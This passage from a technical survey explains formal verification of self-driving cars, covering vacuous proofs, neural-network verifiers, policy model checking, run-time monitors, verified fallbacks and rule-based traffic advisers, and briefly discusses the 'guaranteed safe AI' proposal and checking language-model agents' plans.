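A model over-estimates violations if it allows everything that can really happen and some things that cannot. A proof about the model then also holds for the real car, but some counterexamples may be false alarms. A model under-estimates violations if it leaves out some real behaviour and allows nothing impossible. Every counterexample is then genuine, but the real car may break a rule that the model never breaks. König and colleagues point out that no simplified model can avoid both kinds of error. They prefer to over-estimate because replays can identify false alarms, but there is no comparable remedy for a false proof.

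The model can produce false alarms because its lane changes are abrupt. It can also miss real crashes because it assumes perfect sensors and a car that can always brake at 8 m/s², which may not be possible on a wet road.

The one-second steps can also hide crashes. Suppose two cars, each five metres long, are in the same lane and the rear one is faster by 12 metres per second. At one step its front is one metre behind the other car, and at the next its rear is one metre ahead. It has driven through the other car, but a check that only compares positions at each step finds no contact. A further property could catch this by requiring that two cars in the same lane never swap places unless one changes lanes. The Bosch and Cariad study leaves open how short the steps must be for a proof to be convincing.

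König and colleagues value the "complete lack of human bias" in the search, since nobody has to think of the dangerous scenarios in advance. The two crashes illustrate this advantage over hand-written tests. But people's expectations about traffic still determine what the search can find, because people decided that the road would be straight, that sensors would never fail and that other drivers would always leave a way out.

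### Proofs about situations that never arise

Sometimes a property passes although the situation it describes cannot occur in the model. The Bosch and Cariad team had a good reason to forbid lane changes in one of their checks. Had they also checked

always ( changing lanes → target lane is clear )

with that setting, every planner would have passed, including one that ignored other cars completely. Such a proof is empty, because the condition was never true.

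In this case the engineers had imposed the restriction deliberately. An accidental restriction is more dangerous because they may not know about it. Suppose one of the comments in the code links the planner's "speed of the car ahead" to the wrong variable, so that every car ahead seems to be going fast. The planner would never have a reason to overtake, so it would pass every rule about overtaking, and the list of passes would not show the mistake.

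To detect this, the engineer can have the checker try to prove that the condition never occurs:

always ( not changing lanes )

The engineer wants this property to fail, with a lane change as the counterexample. If the checker proves it instead, no lane change can occur, and the original proof was vacuous.

A condition that does occur is not enough. Take the rule that a car must signal when it changes lanes:

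always ( changing lanes → indicator on )

If the indicator in the model is stuck on, the rule holds no matter what the planner does. The engineer should therefore also check "always (indicator on)" and expect that to fail. Rules with exceptions need more such checks, because the exception may apply in every run. For example, if traffic in the model is always congested, a rule that bans passing on the right except in congestion doesn't test the planner.

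Alberto Griggio and Stefano Tonetta, two co-authors of the Bosch and Cariad study, have since used this trick with Goyal to generate tests in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. They describe a motorway situation, such as a particular sequence of lane changes by the surrounding cars, and assert that it cannot occur. nuXmv refutes the assertion with a run in which the situation occurs. A program turns this run into a scenario for the driving simulator CARLA, choosing exact values where the model has only broad categories, and tests existing driving software on it. The program can generate many versions of the same situation by choosing different values.

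A second program then examines what happened in the simulator. It asks whether the intended situation arose as well as whether the car kept to the property, because a simulated car may behave differently from the model and change the course of events. There are four possible results:

| | Property kept | Property broken |
|---|---|---|
| Intended situation arose | relevant pass | relevant failure |
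| Intended situation did not arise | good behaviour in a different situation | failure in a different situation |

Counting the bottom left result as a pass would be like accepting an empty proof. Either result in the bottom row may mean that the model needs revision. Goyal and colleagues do not need an accurate model of the driving software, because the verdict comes from the simulated run and the model only helps to choose what to simulate. However, they cannot make any claim about runs that they did not simulate.

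### Evidence for approving a vehicle

Regulators now ask manufacturers for an argument that combines different kinds of evidence. On 24 June 2026 a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation under which countries approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. According to a notice by the United Nations (2026), the UN Regulation will count as adopted unless participating countries block it within six months of the notice.

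According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitoring of vehicles in use. It also requires a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's Japanese co-chair explained in March 2026 that the drafts then under discussion relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

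The European Union had already taken a similar approach in Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation sets performance requirements and tests. Because automated driving systems are so complex, it also requires documentation from the manufacturer demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

A model-checking proof could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but it would not be enough alone, because no single validation method is sufficient under the UN rules, according to the law firm Shoosmiths in *UN automated driving regulation*. A manufacturer could not easily rely on road tests alone either. According to Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, a planner of this type would have to drive 255 million miles without an accident for us to be sufficiently certain that it is safe. Even at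 the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in October 2025, this would take about two and a half years. If the planner changed during that time, the miles already driven might no longer count.

Krook finds that the output of formal tools can support a convincing argument that a planner is safe, but that the argument places formal requirements on the vehicle's other subsystems and on its surroundings. Somebody has to show separately that the vehicle and the road meet those requirements. If Bosch and Cariad proved their property for the real planner, the rest of the argument might look like this:

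| What the proof assumes | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The extracted model behaves like the C++ code | Comparison of the two on a large number of inputs |
| The sensors report nearby cars correctly | Error rates from test drives with independent measurements |
| The car can brake at 8 m/s² | Track tests on wet roads and with worn tyres |
| Other drivers leave a way out | Recordings of motorway traffic |
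| The car is on a straight three-lane motorway | Maps, and limits on where the system can be switched on |

Some of these assumptions are false, because motorways have bends and wet roads reduce braking. The manufacturer would have to change the model and repeat the proof, or narrow the conditions in which the car may drive itself. Exposing such assumptions is one benefit of model checking, because a long record of successful test drives does not list the conditions on which the success depended.

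Regulators have begun to ask for such lists for simulations. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. An assessor could reasonably ask for the same information about an environment model, which simplifies traffic in much the same way. For each proved rule, the assessor should also ask for a run in which the situation the rule covers arises. The manufacturer can produce this run with the same model checker.

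The safety case has to remain valid while the vehicle is in use, so the manufacturer needs a new proof for each software update. Automatic extraction lets the manufacturer repeat the check without drawing a new model. Going by the published times, however, only the bounded checks are certain to finish overnight, and they can find a new fault but cannot provide the new proof.

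## Checking systems whose behaviour was learned

The Bosch and Cariad method depended on hand-written code. In 2024 König and colleagues noted that one could also write a deep neural network in C++ and feed it into the same tools. But they then considered this infeasible because of the running time and numerical instability, where small rounding errors affect the result.

A neural network is a long calculation with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program adjusts them until the outputs are good enough on a large set of examples. A hand-written planner contains conditions such as "if the gap is longer than 40 metres", which an extraction program can turn into steps of a transition system. A network has no such conditions, because it puts every input through the same multiplications and additions.

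The inputs are also harder to handle. The Bosch and Cariad planner received a few distances and speeds, whereas a network may receive a camera image of 150,000 numbers or a page of text. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so engineers cannot assume that any part of an old proof still holds.

Robotics researchers have rarely applied formal methods to systems with a learned component of this kind. Azaiez and colleagues surveyed 181 papers on autonomous robots and found only 31 that did, with no more than six from any one year.

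### How a proof about a network works

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose that a tiny network receives a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose because it ignores the fact that the two terms cannot both be large at once. The verifier therefore splits the inputs at zero. If x is positive, the second term is 0, and if x is negative, the first term is 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases. These two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

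In a larger network, every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need such a split, so 50 such ReLUs could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, which is another form of state explosion. Modern verifiers avoid most splits by calculating tighter bounds, and they run many calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

An annual competition measures how far these methods have come. In July 2026 the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Its results on five of the 24 sets of questions were:

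| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | 17 minutes on average | 8 | 12 | 1 |
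| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Some of the questions about VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change. The questions about vision transformers exclude those that simple methods could settle, and transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLUs.

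The traffic sign networks achieved between 82% and 96% accuracy in ordinary tests on German signs. But in 36 of 45 cases, the verifier found a slightly altered image that the network classified differently. The cases cover only three images per network, each tested with five limits on how much a pixel may change, so they don't provide a reliable failure rate.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and a verifier can prove 66% of them safe against changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, classifies only 57% correctly, and a verifier can prove 35% safe.

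The numerical problem that worried the Bosch and Cariad team also remains. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. The organisers tightened their rules on this in 2026 but acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may still appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network.

A verifier can itself be wrong. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim without a proof that no counterexample exists is harder to check. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample to any of them, but the designers of the questions warn that these questions may not reveal faulty verifiers, and ACT received penalties for ten incorrect results on other questions. The runner-up, Vibecheck,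 received none. Its two developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require every program to supply a proof that others can check.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Most questions in the competition concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not alter the output. For an image x and a limit ε, the property is

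for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε: class(x′) = class(x)

A proof of robustness is useful against tampering and camera noise, but it does not show that the system obeys traffic rules. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can still be robust if it makes the same mistake on every similar image. The proof also covers only images close to those already collected.

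The rule about giving way would need something like

for every image x: (x shows a pedestrian crossing) → the car gives way

Nobody can write the part in brackets as a formula over pixels. A pedestrian may be a child in a raincoat, a person half hidden by a van, or someone pushing a bicycle. Engineers turned to machine learning because they could not define such things by hand. They could use a second network to label which images show pedestrians, but then the proof would only show that the two networks' outputs match.

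The aircraft networks avoid this problem because their five inputs directly describe the state of two aircraft. Guy Katz and colleagues, who published the properties in 2017, could therefore require that the network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This requirement is close to a legal rule. Verifiers can now determine whether each such property holds within two minutes, although some checks originally took days or never finished. Similar proofs might be possible for a learned driving planner that receives positions and speeds from separate perception software.

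For images, a program that generates them can replace the missing formula. In the fourth row of the table, a network generates pictures of a car from its distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every picture generated from a small range of these five numbers. The engineer knows the correct distance because it is an input to the generator. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and real cars may look different.

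Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied a similar idea to steering. They trained four small networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, to steer a simulated car from camera images. At many points along a road, they captured the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or with a low sun, and then blended the two images:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

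The verifier then has one unknown per image, the strength of the fog, instead of thousands of unknown pixels. It calculates how far the steering can move from its clear-weather value at any fog strength.

At speed v, a constant steering error δ moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about v²t²δ/2L in time t. The simulated car travels at 20 mph and has 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. If an error lasts 1.85 seconds, the car can tolerate an average error of up to 0.84 degrees.

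On a simulated highway, the calculation agreed with test drives in all six cases with fog, darkness or low sun. The researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds to fit drives on that highway, which weakens this evidence, though a fairly wide range of values would have given the same verdicts. On a second road, the calculation agreed in four of six cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier could not provide a proof, because it allowed the fog or darkness to vary along the road in the worst possible way.

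For a network trained only in clear weather, the calculated error on the second road was 69% of the limit in full fog and 101% in a blend with 41% fog. Ghalan and colleagues take this as evidence that failures can occur between the tested conditions. However, the car also left its lane in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit. The calculation therefore seems incomplete, perhaps because a drifting car receives images from positions that the researchers did not include. They have not yet driven the car in the intermediate fog.

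The method takes only a few minutes per case on one graphics processor. But it compares the network's steering only with the same network's steering in clear weather, and the network controls nothing else. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys systems that use learned software all the way from sensors to driving plan, and describes their formal verification as "much less developed than empirical benchmarking". Specialised verifiers have therefore made the 2024 judgement out of date for small networks and narrow properties, but not for a complete learned driving system.

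### Trained policies in a finite world

A learned decision-maker is easier to check if it acts in a simulated world with a finite number of states. Its policy determines which action it takes in each state. The policy may be a neural network, but the checker does not have to analyse the calculation inside it. It can build a transition system by running the network:

1. Give the network the input for the initial state and record the action it chooses.
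2. Add every state that can follow this action, with its probability.
3. Do the same for each new state until no new ones appear.

The resulting Markov chain contains only the states the policy can reach, which may be far fewer than those in the simulated world. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that builds such a chain and passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

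Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied COOL-MC to a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation is based on about 17,000 patient records. The policy receives 47 numbers describing the patient and chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure.

A simplified version in the paper shows how the calculation works. With treatment A, a patient survives with probability 0.3 and otherwise enters an intermediate condition, from which the chance of survival is 0.8. With treatment B, the patient enters the intermediate condition with probability 0.4 and otherwise dies. For a policy that chooses A, the checker finds

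P( eventually survival ) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

and for one that chooses B, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These values are exact for the model, whereas simulating a sample of patients would give only estimates.

In the full model, the trained policy achieved the highest survival probability that any policy could. Gross then removed individual inputs and measured how much the policy's behaviour changed. The policy relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received, and much less on how the patient's condition was developing, so it may fail on patients who differ from those in the records. Survival probabilities alone could not have revealed this weakness, because the policy was already optimal in the model.

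According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), this kind of check works for networks of any size, but only if the policy has no memory and the states and actions are discrete. A driving policy could meet these conditions if engineers divided positions and speeds into steps. Fixing the policy removes the car's own choices from the search, but the checker still has to consider everything the other drivers might do, so the search would shrink less than it does for a patient. If the policy takes camera images as input, engineers also need a program that generates an image for every state.

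### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model carries out tasks by writing commands that other programs execute, for example to send a file or make a payment. Proving that the model never writes an unlawful command by checking every possible input is infeasible. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. A proof is feasible only for a set of inputs with enough structure to describe compactly.

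Proofs about a model's internal workings are still very narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) took a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and replaced one of its mechanisms with a program simple enough to analyse. A solver then proved several properties of the resulting circuit for 1,280 prompts. These proofs do not apply to the original GPT-2.

It is more practical to check what the agent intends to do. A plan is short and explicit, and a program can examine it before any command runs. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025), in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, split plans for transferring personal data into single actions and compared each one with Article 16 of Japan's data protection act. The rule has a simple logical form:

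lawful ↔ (within the stated purpose or consent given or an exception applies)

The exceptions include protecting someone's life when consent is difficult to obtain. A computer can apply this formula instantly, but someone first has to decide whether an action falls within the stated purpose. Nguyen and colleagues used language models for the whole judgement instead of a formal checker. Three copies of GPT-3.5-turbo assess the law, the business context and the privacy risks, and a fourth makes the decision.

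On 200 test cases written for the study, this arrangement was right 72% of the time, compared with 51% for a single copy. Both recognised all 50 clear violations, but the four copies approved 90% of the clearly lawful actions and the single copy only 16%. In the other 100 cases, which depended on consent or were ambiguous, the four copies gave 49 correct answers, about as many as tossing a coin would, since there were only two possible answers. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo and would probably score higher.

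A better division of labour might be for the language model to supply the facts and for a model checker to apply the rule. The checker could then examine the plan as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues judge each action separately, so they could miss a plan that collects data with consent and uses the data again after the customer has withdrawn it. A property such as

always ( using data outside the purpose → (consent still valid or an exception applies) )

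would expose the problem if the environment model let customers withdraw consent at any step.

Even then, the proof would depend on the language model's judgement of what the purpose covers, and it would apply only to the plan the checker examined. An agent may change its plan after an error message or a new instruction, and the new plan needs another check, possibly while the agent is running.

### The proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI

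*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using the same three components for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

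These components correspond to the environment model, the normative model and the model checker used for a car. The proposal is much more ambitious because it is meant for very capable AI systems, whose actions could affect far more than nearby traffic.

Critics have concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs deal with symbols, not the physical world. He believed that the most serious threats from AI involve processes too complex to model in the necessary detail, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body.

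Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact, because it can allow for a range of possibilities. But this raises the same problem as the model of the pedestrian at the kerb, which either made every useful car fail the check or left out how some real pedestrians behave.

AI has become much better at writing proofs since 2024, which makes the verifier more realistic, but this progress helps less with the world model. Earlier language models struggled to model existing software accurately, even with the complete code. No such code exists for a human body or an economy. The specification is at least as difficult, because "harm" is harder to define than "pedestrian". The proposal therefore seems most promising for narrow technical systems whose behaviour engineers already describe with reliable equations.

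### Prakken's training approach

Prakken's training approach relies on practice and testing, without a guarantee. In 2017 he thought most developers of self-driving cars already worked largely this way. He considered the approach more realistic for systems with modest tasks than for robots in daily life, where it might require solving the old problem of giving computers common sense. He left open which group cars belong to.

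He also thought that the opacity of learned systems matters less here than in legal advice, because a car must behave lawfully but need not justify its behaviour. If it breaks the law, a log of its internal actions may be enough for a court. This seems too optimistic for a large neural network. A log can show that the network failed to report a pedestrian, but the millions of numbers recorded may not reveal why.

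The great advantage of training and testing is that they can use examples where no formula exists. People can recognise a pedestrian in a photograph without being able to define one, so they can label a million photographs and count the network's mistakes. The test covers real images, including kinds that no generator would produce.

The disadvantage is the number of tests required. Suppose that a car fails to give way with probability p in each encounter, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to be at most 5%, n must be at least about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails less than once in a million encounters, testers therefore need about three million encounters without a failure. The encounters must also resemble those the car will meet in use.

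The number of tests also strengthens Prakken's case for a formal specification of traffic law. Three million encounters are too many for lawyers to review for whether the car gave way as the law requires, but a program could check them all using formulas like those that Maierhofer and colleagues applied to recorded traffic.

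## Checking at run time what could not be settled beforehand

Prakken inferred that if off-line checking is of limited value, designers have to let the system reason about the law or train it to behave lawfully. Designers could also keep the normative model and apply it while the car drives. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) starts from almost the same premise as Prakken. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification*, which outlines a project with Ford, calls verification before launch infeasible because nobody knows the car's environment in advance. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, adds that there would be too many scenarios to verify even if engineers grouped similar ones together. Their framework therefore verifies each planned movement during the drive.

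A check on the road can be much smaller than an off-line one, because it only has to cover the vehicles nearby and the next few seconds. But it must finish in a fraction of a second, and if it finds a problem, the car has to deal with it while moving.

### Monitoring what the car does

A run-time monitor evaluates the formal rules on observed behaviour. The monitor that Rizaldi and colleagues built for the German overtaking rules works in three stages:

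1. The car records its own position, speed, acceleration and outline at each time step, and those of the road users it observes.
2. A program turns these numbers into truth values for the terms in the rules. To decide whether the car is inside a lane, for example, it tests whether all four corners of the car's outline lie in the lane and whether any edge crosses a boundary.
3. Another program evaluates the temporal formulas on the resulting sequence of truth values.

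The monitor needs no model of the car's software, so it works equally well for a hand-written planner and a neural network. It still depends on the car's sensors and on the thresholds engineers set for vague terms. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, it will not appear in the record, and the monitor will not detect a failure to keep a safe distance from it.

A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. For example, one rule gives a car three seconds to restore its distance after another vehicle cuts in. After two seconds, the monitor cannot yet determine whether the car will comply. If the car has not complied after three seconds, the monitor can only report the violation.

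Some definitions delay the result further. Rizaldi and colleagues' program recognises an overtaking manoeuvre only once the car is fully back in its original lane. If the car pulls out dangerously close in front of a faster vehicle and returns 12 seconds later, the monitor can report the dangerous lane change only then. If the car stays in the left lane, the program discards the manoeuvre and finds no breach of the overtaking rules. The delay does not matter when examining a black box after an accident, one of the team's intended uses. A monitor meant to prevent accidents should apply the rule to every move to the left, whether or not the car later returns.

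A planner can avoid the delay by submitting its plan to the monitor before the car carries it out. But monitors typically return only a verdict or a measure of how well the plan meets the rules (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023, *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*). If the monitor rejects the plan, the planner has to find another by trial and error, perhaps after many attempts.

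### Finding the lawful plans that remain

On-line verification can first narrow down the choices. The program computes the car's reachable set, which is every combination of position and speed the car could have at each future moment, and removes the unlawful combinations.

Suppose a car is 18 metres from a junction and travelling at 10 m/s. A vehicle with priority will block the junction for the next few seconds. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s².

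1. After one second, the car will be between 6 and 11 metres further on, at a speed between 2 and 12 metres per second.
2. After two seconds, it will be between 6.25 and 24 metres further on. The program removes everything beyond 18 metres, because the car would be in the junction.
3. The program then removes earlier states that lead only to removed ones. A car that has gone 11 metres and is doing 12 metres per second will be in the junction one second later even if it brakes fully, so the program removes this state too.

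Irani Liu and Althoff combine this calculation with model checking. They use the model checker to find the runs that keep the rule, instead of the usual search for a run that breaks it. The planner receives these runs as "driving corridors", which are limits on position and speed at each moment.

Their program first computes everything the car can reach without a collision and applies the traffic rules afterwards. *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) describes a program that applies the rules at every step, so it doesn't explore what the car could do after a breach. In a give-way scene much like the example above, this cut the computation time from 185 to 12 milliseconds. In two other scenes, the time fell from 37 to 11 milliseconds and from 204 to 22.

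Another test used 125 recorded scenes of vehicles joining a German motorway from a slip road. Looking 2.4 seconds ahead, the computation finished within 70 milliseconds on a laptop in three quarters of the scenes. Eleven scenes took more than 100 milliseconds, and the slowest, with three vehicles joining, took 332.

Lercher and Althoff compare these times with the 2.4 seconds and suggest that the method is fast enough for real driving. The comparison seems generous, because Pek, in a paper on what such methods still lacked, mentions planners that replan at least 20 times a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each plan. In the 332 milliseconds the slowest scene takes, a car doing 108 km/h covers about 10 metres, and the planner still has to choose a path afterwards.

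Heavy traffic makes the computing time hard to predict. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore compute a quick, cautious answer from a coarse model and refine it for as long as time allows. If time runs out, the car uses the answer computed so far, which may make it drive more cautiously than necessary.

The reachable set is also approximate. Lercher and Althoff's program makes it slightly too large so that it includes every lawful plan. An empty set means that the car has no lawful plan, provided the predictions about other vehicles are right, but there may be no lawful plan even when the set is not empty. Allowing too much behaviour is safe in an off-line proof, but here the aim is to find one good plan, and the extra behaviour can make a situation with no lawful plan look acceptable. Lercher and Althoff therefore rely on the planner to ensure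 that the path it finally chooses obeys the rules.

### Always having a way to stop

A program that looks only a few seconds ahead can also accept a plan that leaves the car unable to stop in time. In the example, the car could brake at 2 m/s² for one second and then hold its speed. After two seconds it would be 1 metre from the junction, travelling at 8 m/s. A program that looks two seconds ahead would keep this plan because the car has not yet broken a rule, even though it needs 4 metres to stop.

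The usual remedy is to require a verified fallback, a manoeuvre that takes the car to a safe state:

1. The planner proposes its next movement.
2. The program checks that movement together with a fallback that starts where it ends.
3. If both are safe, the car carries out the movement and stores the fallback.
4. If the next check fails or does not finish in time, the car carries out the stored fallback.

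The car therefore never depends on a calculation that is still running. If it starts with a safe fallback, it always has one, as long as the assumptions about the car and other road users hold. The plan that ends one metre from the junction fails at the second step.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, use this method to achieve what they call legal safety, meaning that a car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. This requires planning for much more than the most likely behaviour of others, but not for the mistakes that Dutch courts expect drivers to foresee. The owner of a car that is legally safe in this sense could therefore still be liable for an accident.

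A designer also has to find a suitable safe state. Standing still is suitable on many streets but not on a railway crossing. On a motorway, the fallback could end with the car following the vehicle ahead under a cruise control system proved safe.

### Checking that the off-line proof still applies

Some monitors check the assumptions of an off-line proof instead of the traffic rules. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a technique that derives a monitor from the verified model. The monitor checks whether the machine and its surroundings still fit the model.

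Suppose that a proof assumes the car brakes exactly as hard as its software commands. The monitor measures the speed every 0.1 seconds. If v is one measurement, v⁺ the next and a the commanded acceleration, it checks

|v⁺ − (v + 0.1a)| ≤ tolerance

If a car travelling at 20 m/s is commanded to brake at 8 m/s², its speed should be 19.2 m/s at the next measurement, 0.1 seconds later. On an icy road it might be 19.7 m/s, which means the car is braking at only 3 m/s². The difference of 0.5 m/s exceeds the monitor's tolerance of 0.1 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm.

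Such formulas are quick to evaluate. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains that the verified models themselves would be of little use on board, because they contain open choices and differential equations. KeYmaera X, the proof assistant that Ishii used, reduces them beforehand to arithmetic on pairs of successive measurements. Ishii checked Autoware in a similar way, but from logs after each simulated drive.

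ModelPlex can catch a bad decision before it takes effect. Its monitor sits between the controller and the brakes or motor, compares each command with the model, and can replace it with a safe fallback. The controller doesn't have to be verified, so what was proved about the model could still hold when a learned controller makes mistakes.

A change in the physical world is harder to handle because the monitor can detect it only from its effects. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows that its monitor detects a departure from the model at the earliest possible point, and that the system could recover in the model if the fallback intervened at once. On ice, however, the car no longer brakes as the model assumes, and the fallback may rely on the same brakes. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop at 8 m/s² but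 67 metres at 3 m/s². If it has only 30 metres, even an immediate alarm is too late. The engineer can avoid this by assuming weaker brakes in the original proof, but the car must then keep longer gaps on dry roads.

Mitsch and Platzer also extend the method to imprecise sensors. This is necessary because a tight tolerance turns measurement noise into false alarms, and a loose one hides real changes.

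A monitor could check several assumptions of the proof that Bosch and Cariad would need for their real planner, such as how hard the car brakes and whether other drivers leave it a way out. The monitor could not easily check that the sensors detect every nearby car, because it receives its data from the same sensors. It also would not detect events for which the model has no variable, such as the car driving past a waving police officer, because the car's movement can still fit the model perfectly.

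Engineers can also use these monitors before a car goes into service. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) connects one to a simulation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how self-driving cars should avoid collisions. An alarm during the simulation indicates a difference between the simulated car and the verified model, and the engineer can correct whichever is wrong.

### Cars that consult the rules

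Several teams have built versions of Prakken's reasoning approach. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher built a separate adviser that a car can consult about the rules (*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, 2022). They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and left out those that do not concern autonomous cars, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility. They wrote the rest as 313 rules in the programming language Prolog, because some rules of the Code needed more than one Prolog rule.

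The car sends the adviser a list of its beliefs and intentions, and says whether there is an emergency. The adviser finds every rule whose conditions are all on the list and returns the actions those rules give. It marks each action "must" if the law requires it, or "should" if the Code recommends it. For example, if a car has left a foggy area with its fog lights on, the adviser replies that it must switch them off. A query from a car approaching a red light took about a millisecond.

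Collenette and colleagues tested two simple cars on a simulated grid of roads. One followed all the advice, and the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "musts". Both obeyed traffic lights and overtook safely, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane afterwards and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

The paper's description of this car as, strictly speaking, driving legally seems doubtful. In the fog example, the adviser's output also includes duties to drive with care and attention and to show consideration for others, which turning in front of oncoming traffic hardly meets. The car could still turn because nobody had translated "care" or "consideration" into actions, so the adviser has the same difficulty with vague terms as an off-line check. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following the more specific "shoulds" can partly stand in for such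 duties.

The adviser also leaves the car to resolve conflicts between rules. The Highway Code has much the same order of priority as the Dutch regulations, but the program does not represent it. Collenette and colleagues expect most conflicts to be easy to resolve because only one of the rules will be a "must". That would not help when an officer waves a car through a red light, since drivers are legally required to obey both the officer and the light.

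A rule may also fail to apply without anyone noticing. The adviser matches terms exactly, so if the car reports "visibility_clear" and the rule contains "visibilityClear", the rule does not apply. The rule and query printed in the paper differ in this way, but the printed answer is correct, so the working program presumably uses consistent names. The same failure occurs if the car does not recognise a sign, because it then never reports the sign.

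A logic with priorities can resolve conflicts such as the one at the red light. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in one such logic, defeasible deontic logic. A program using these encoded rules can apply exceptions as they arise, so nobody has to compile them into temporal logic first. According to Collenette and colleagues, the team simulated several overtaking scenarios to test whether the program could correctly judge when overtaking was safe, and had experts in the field interpret the scenarios. The program needed a detailed description of the surroundings, and the quality of its answers depended on the quality of that description.

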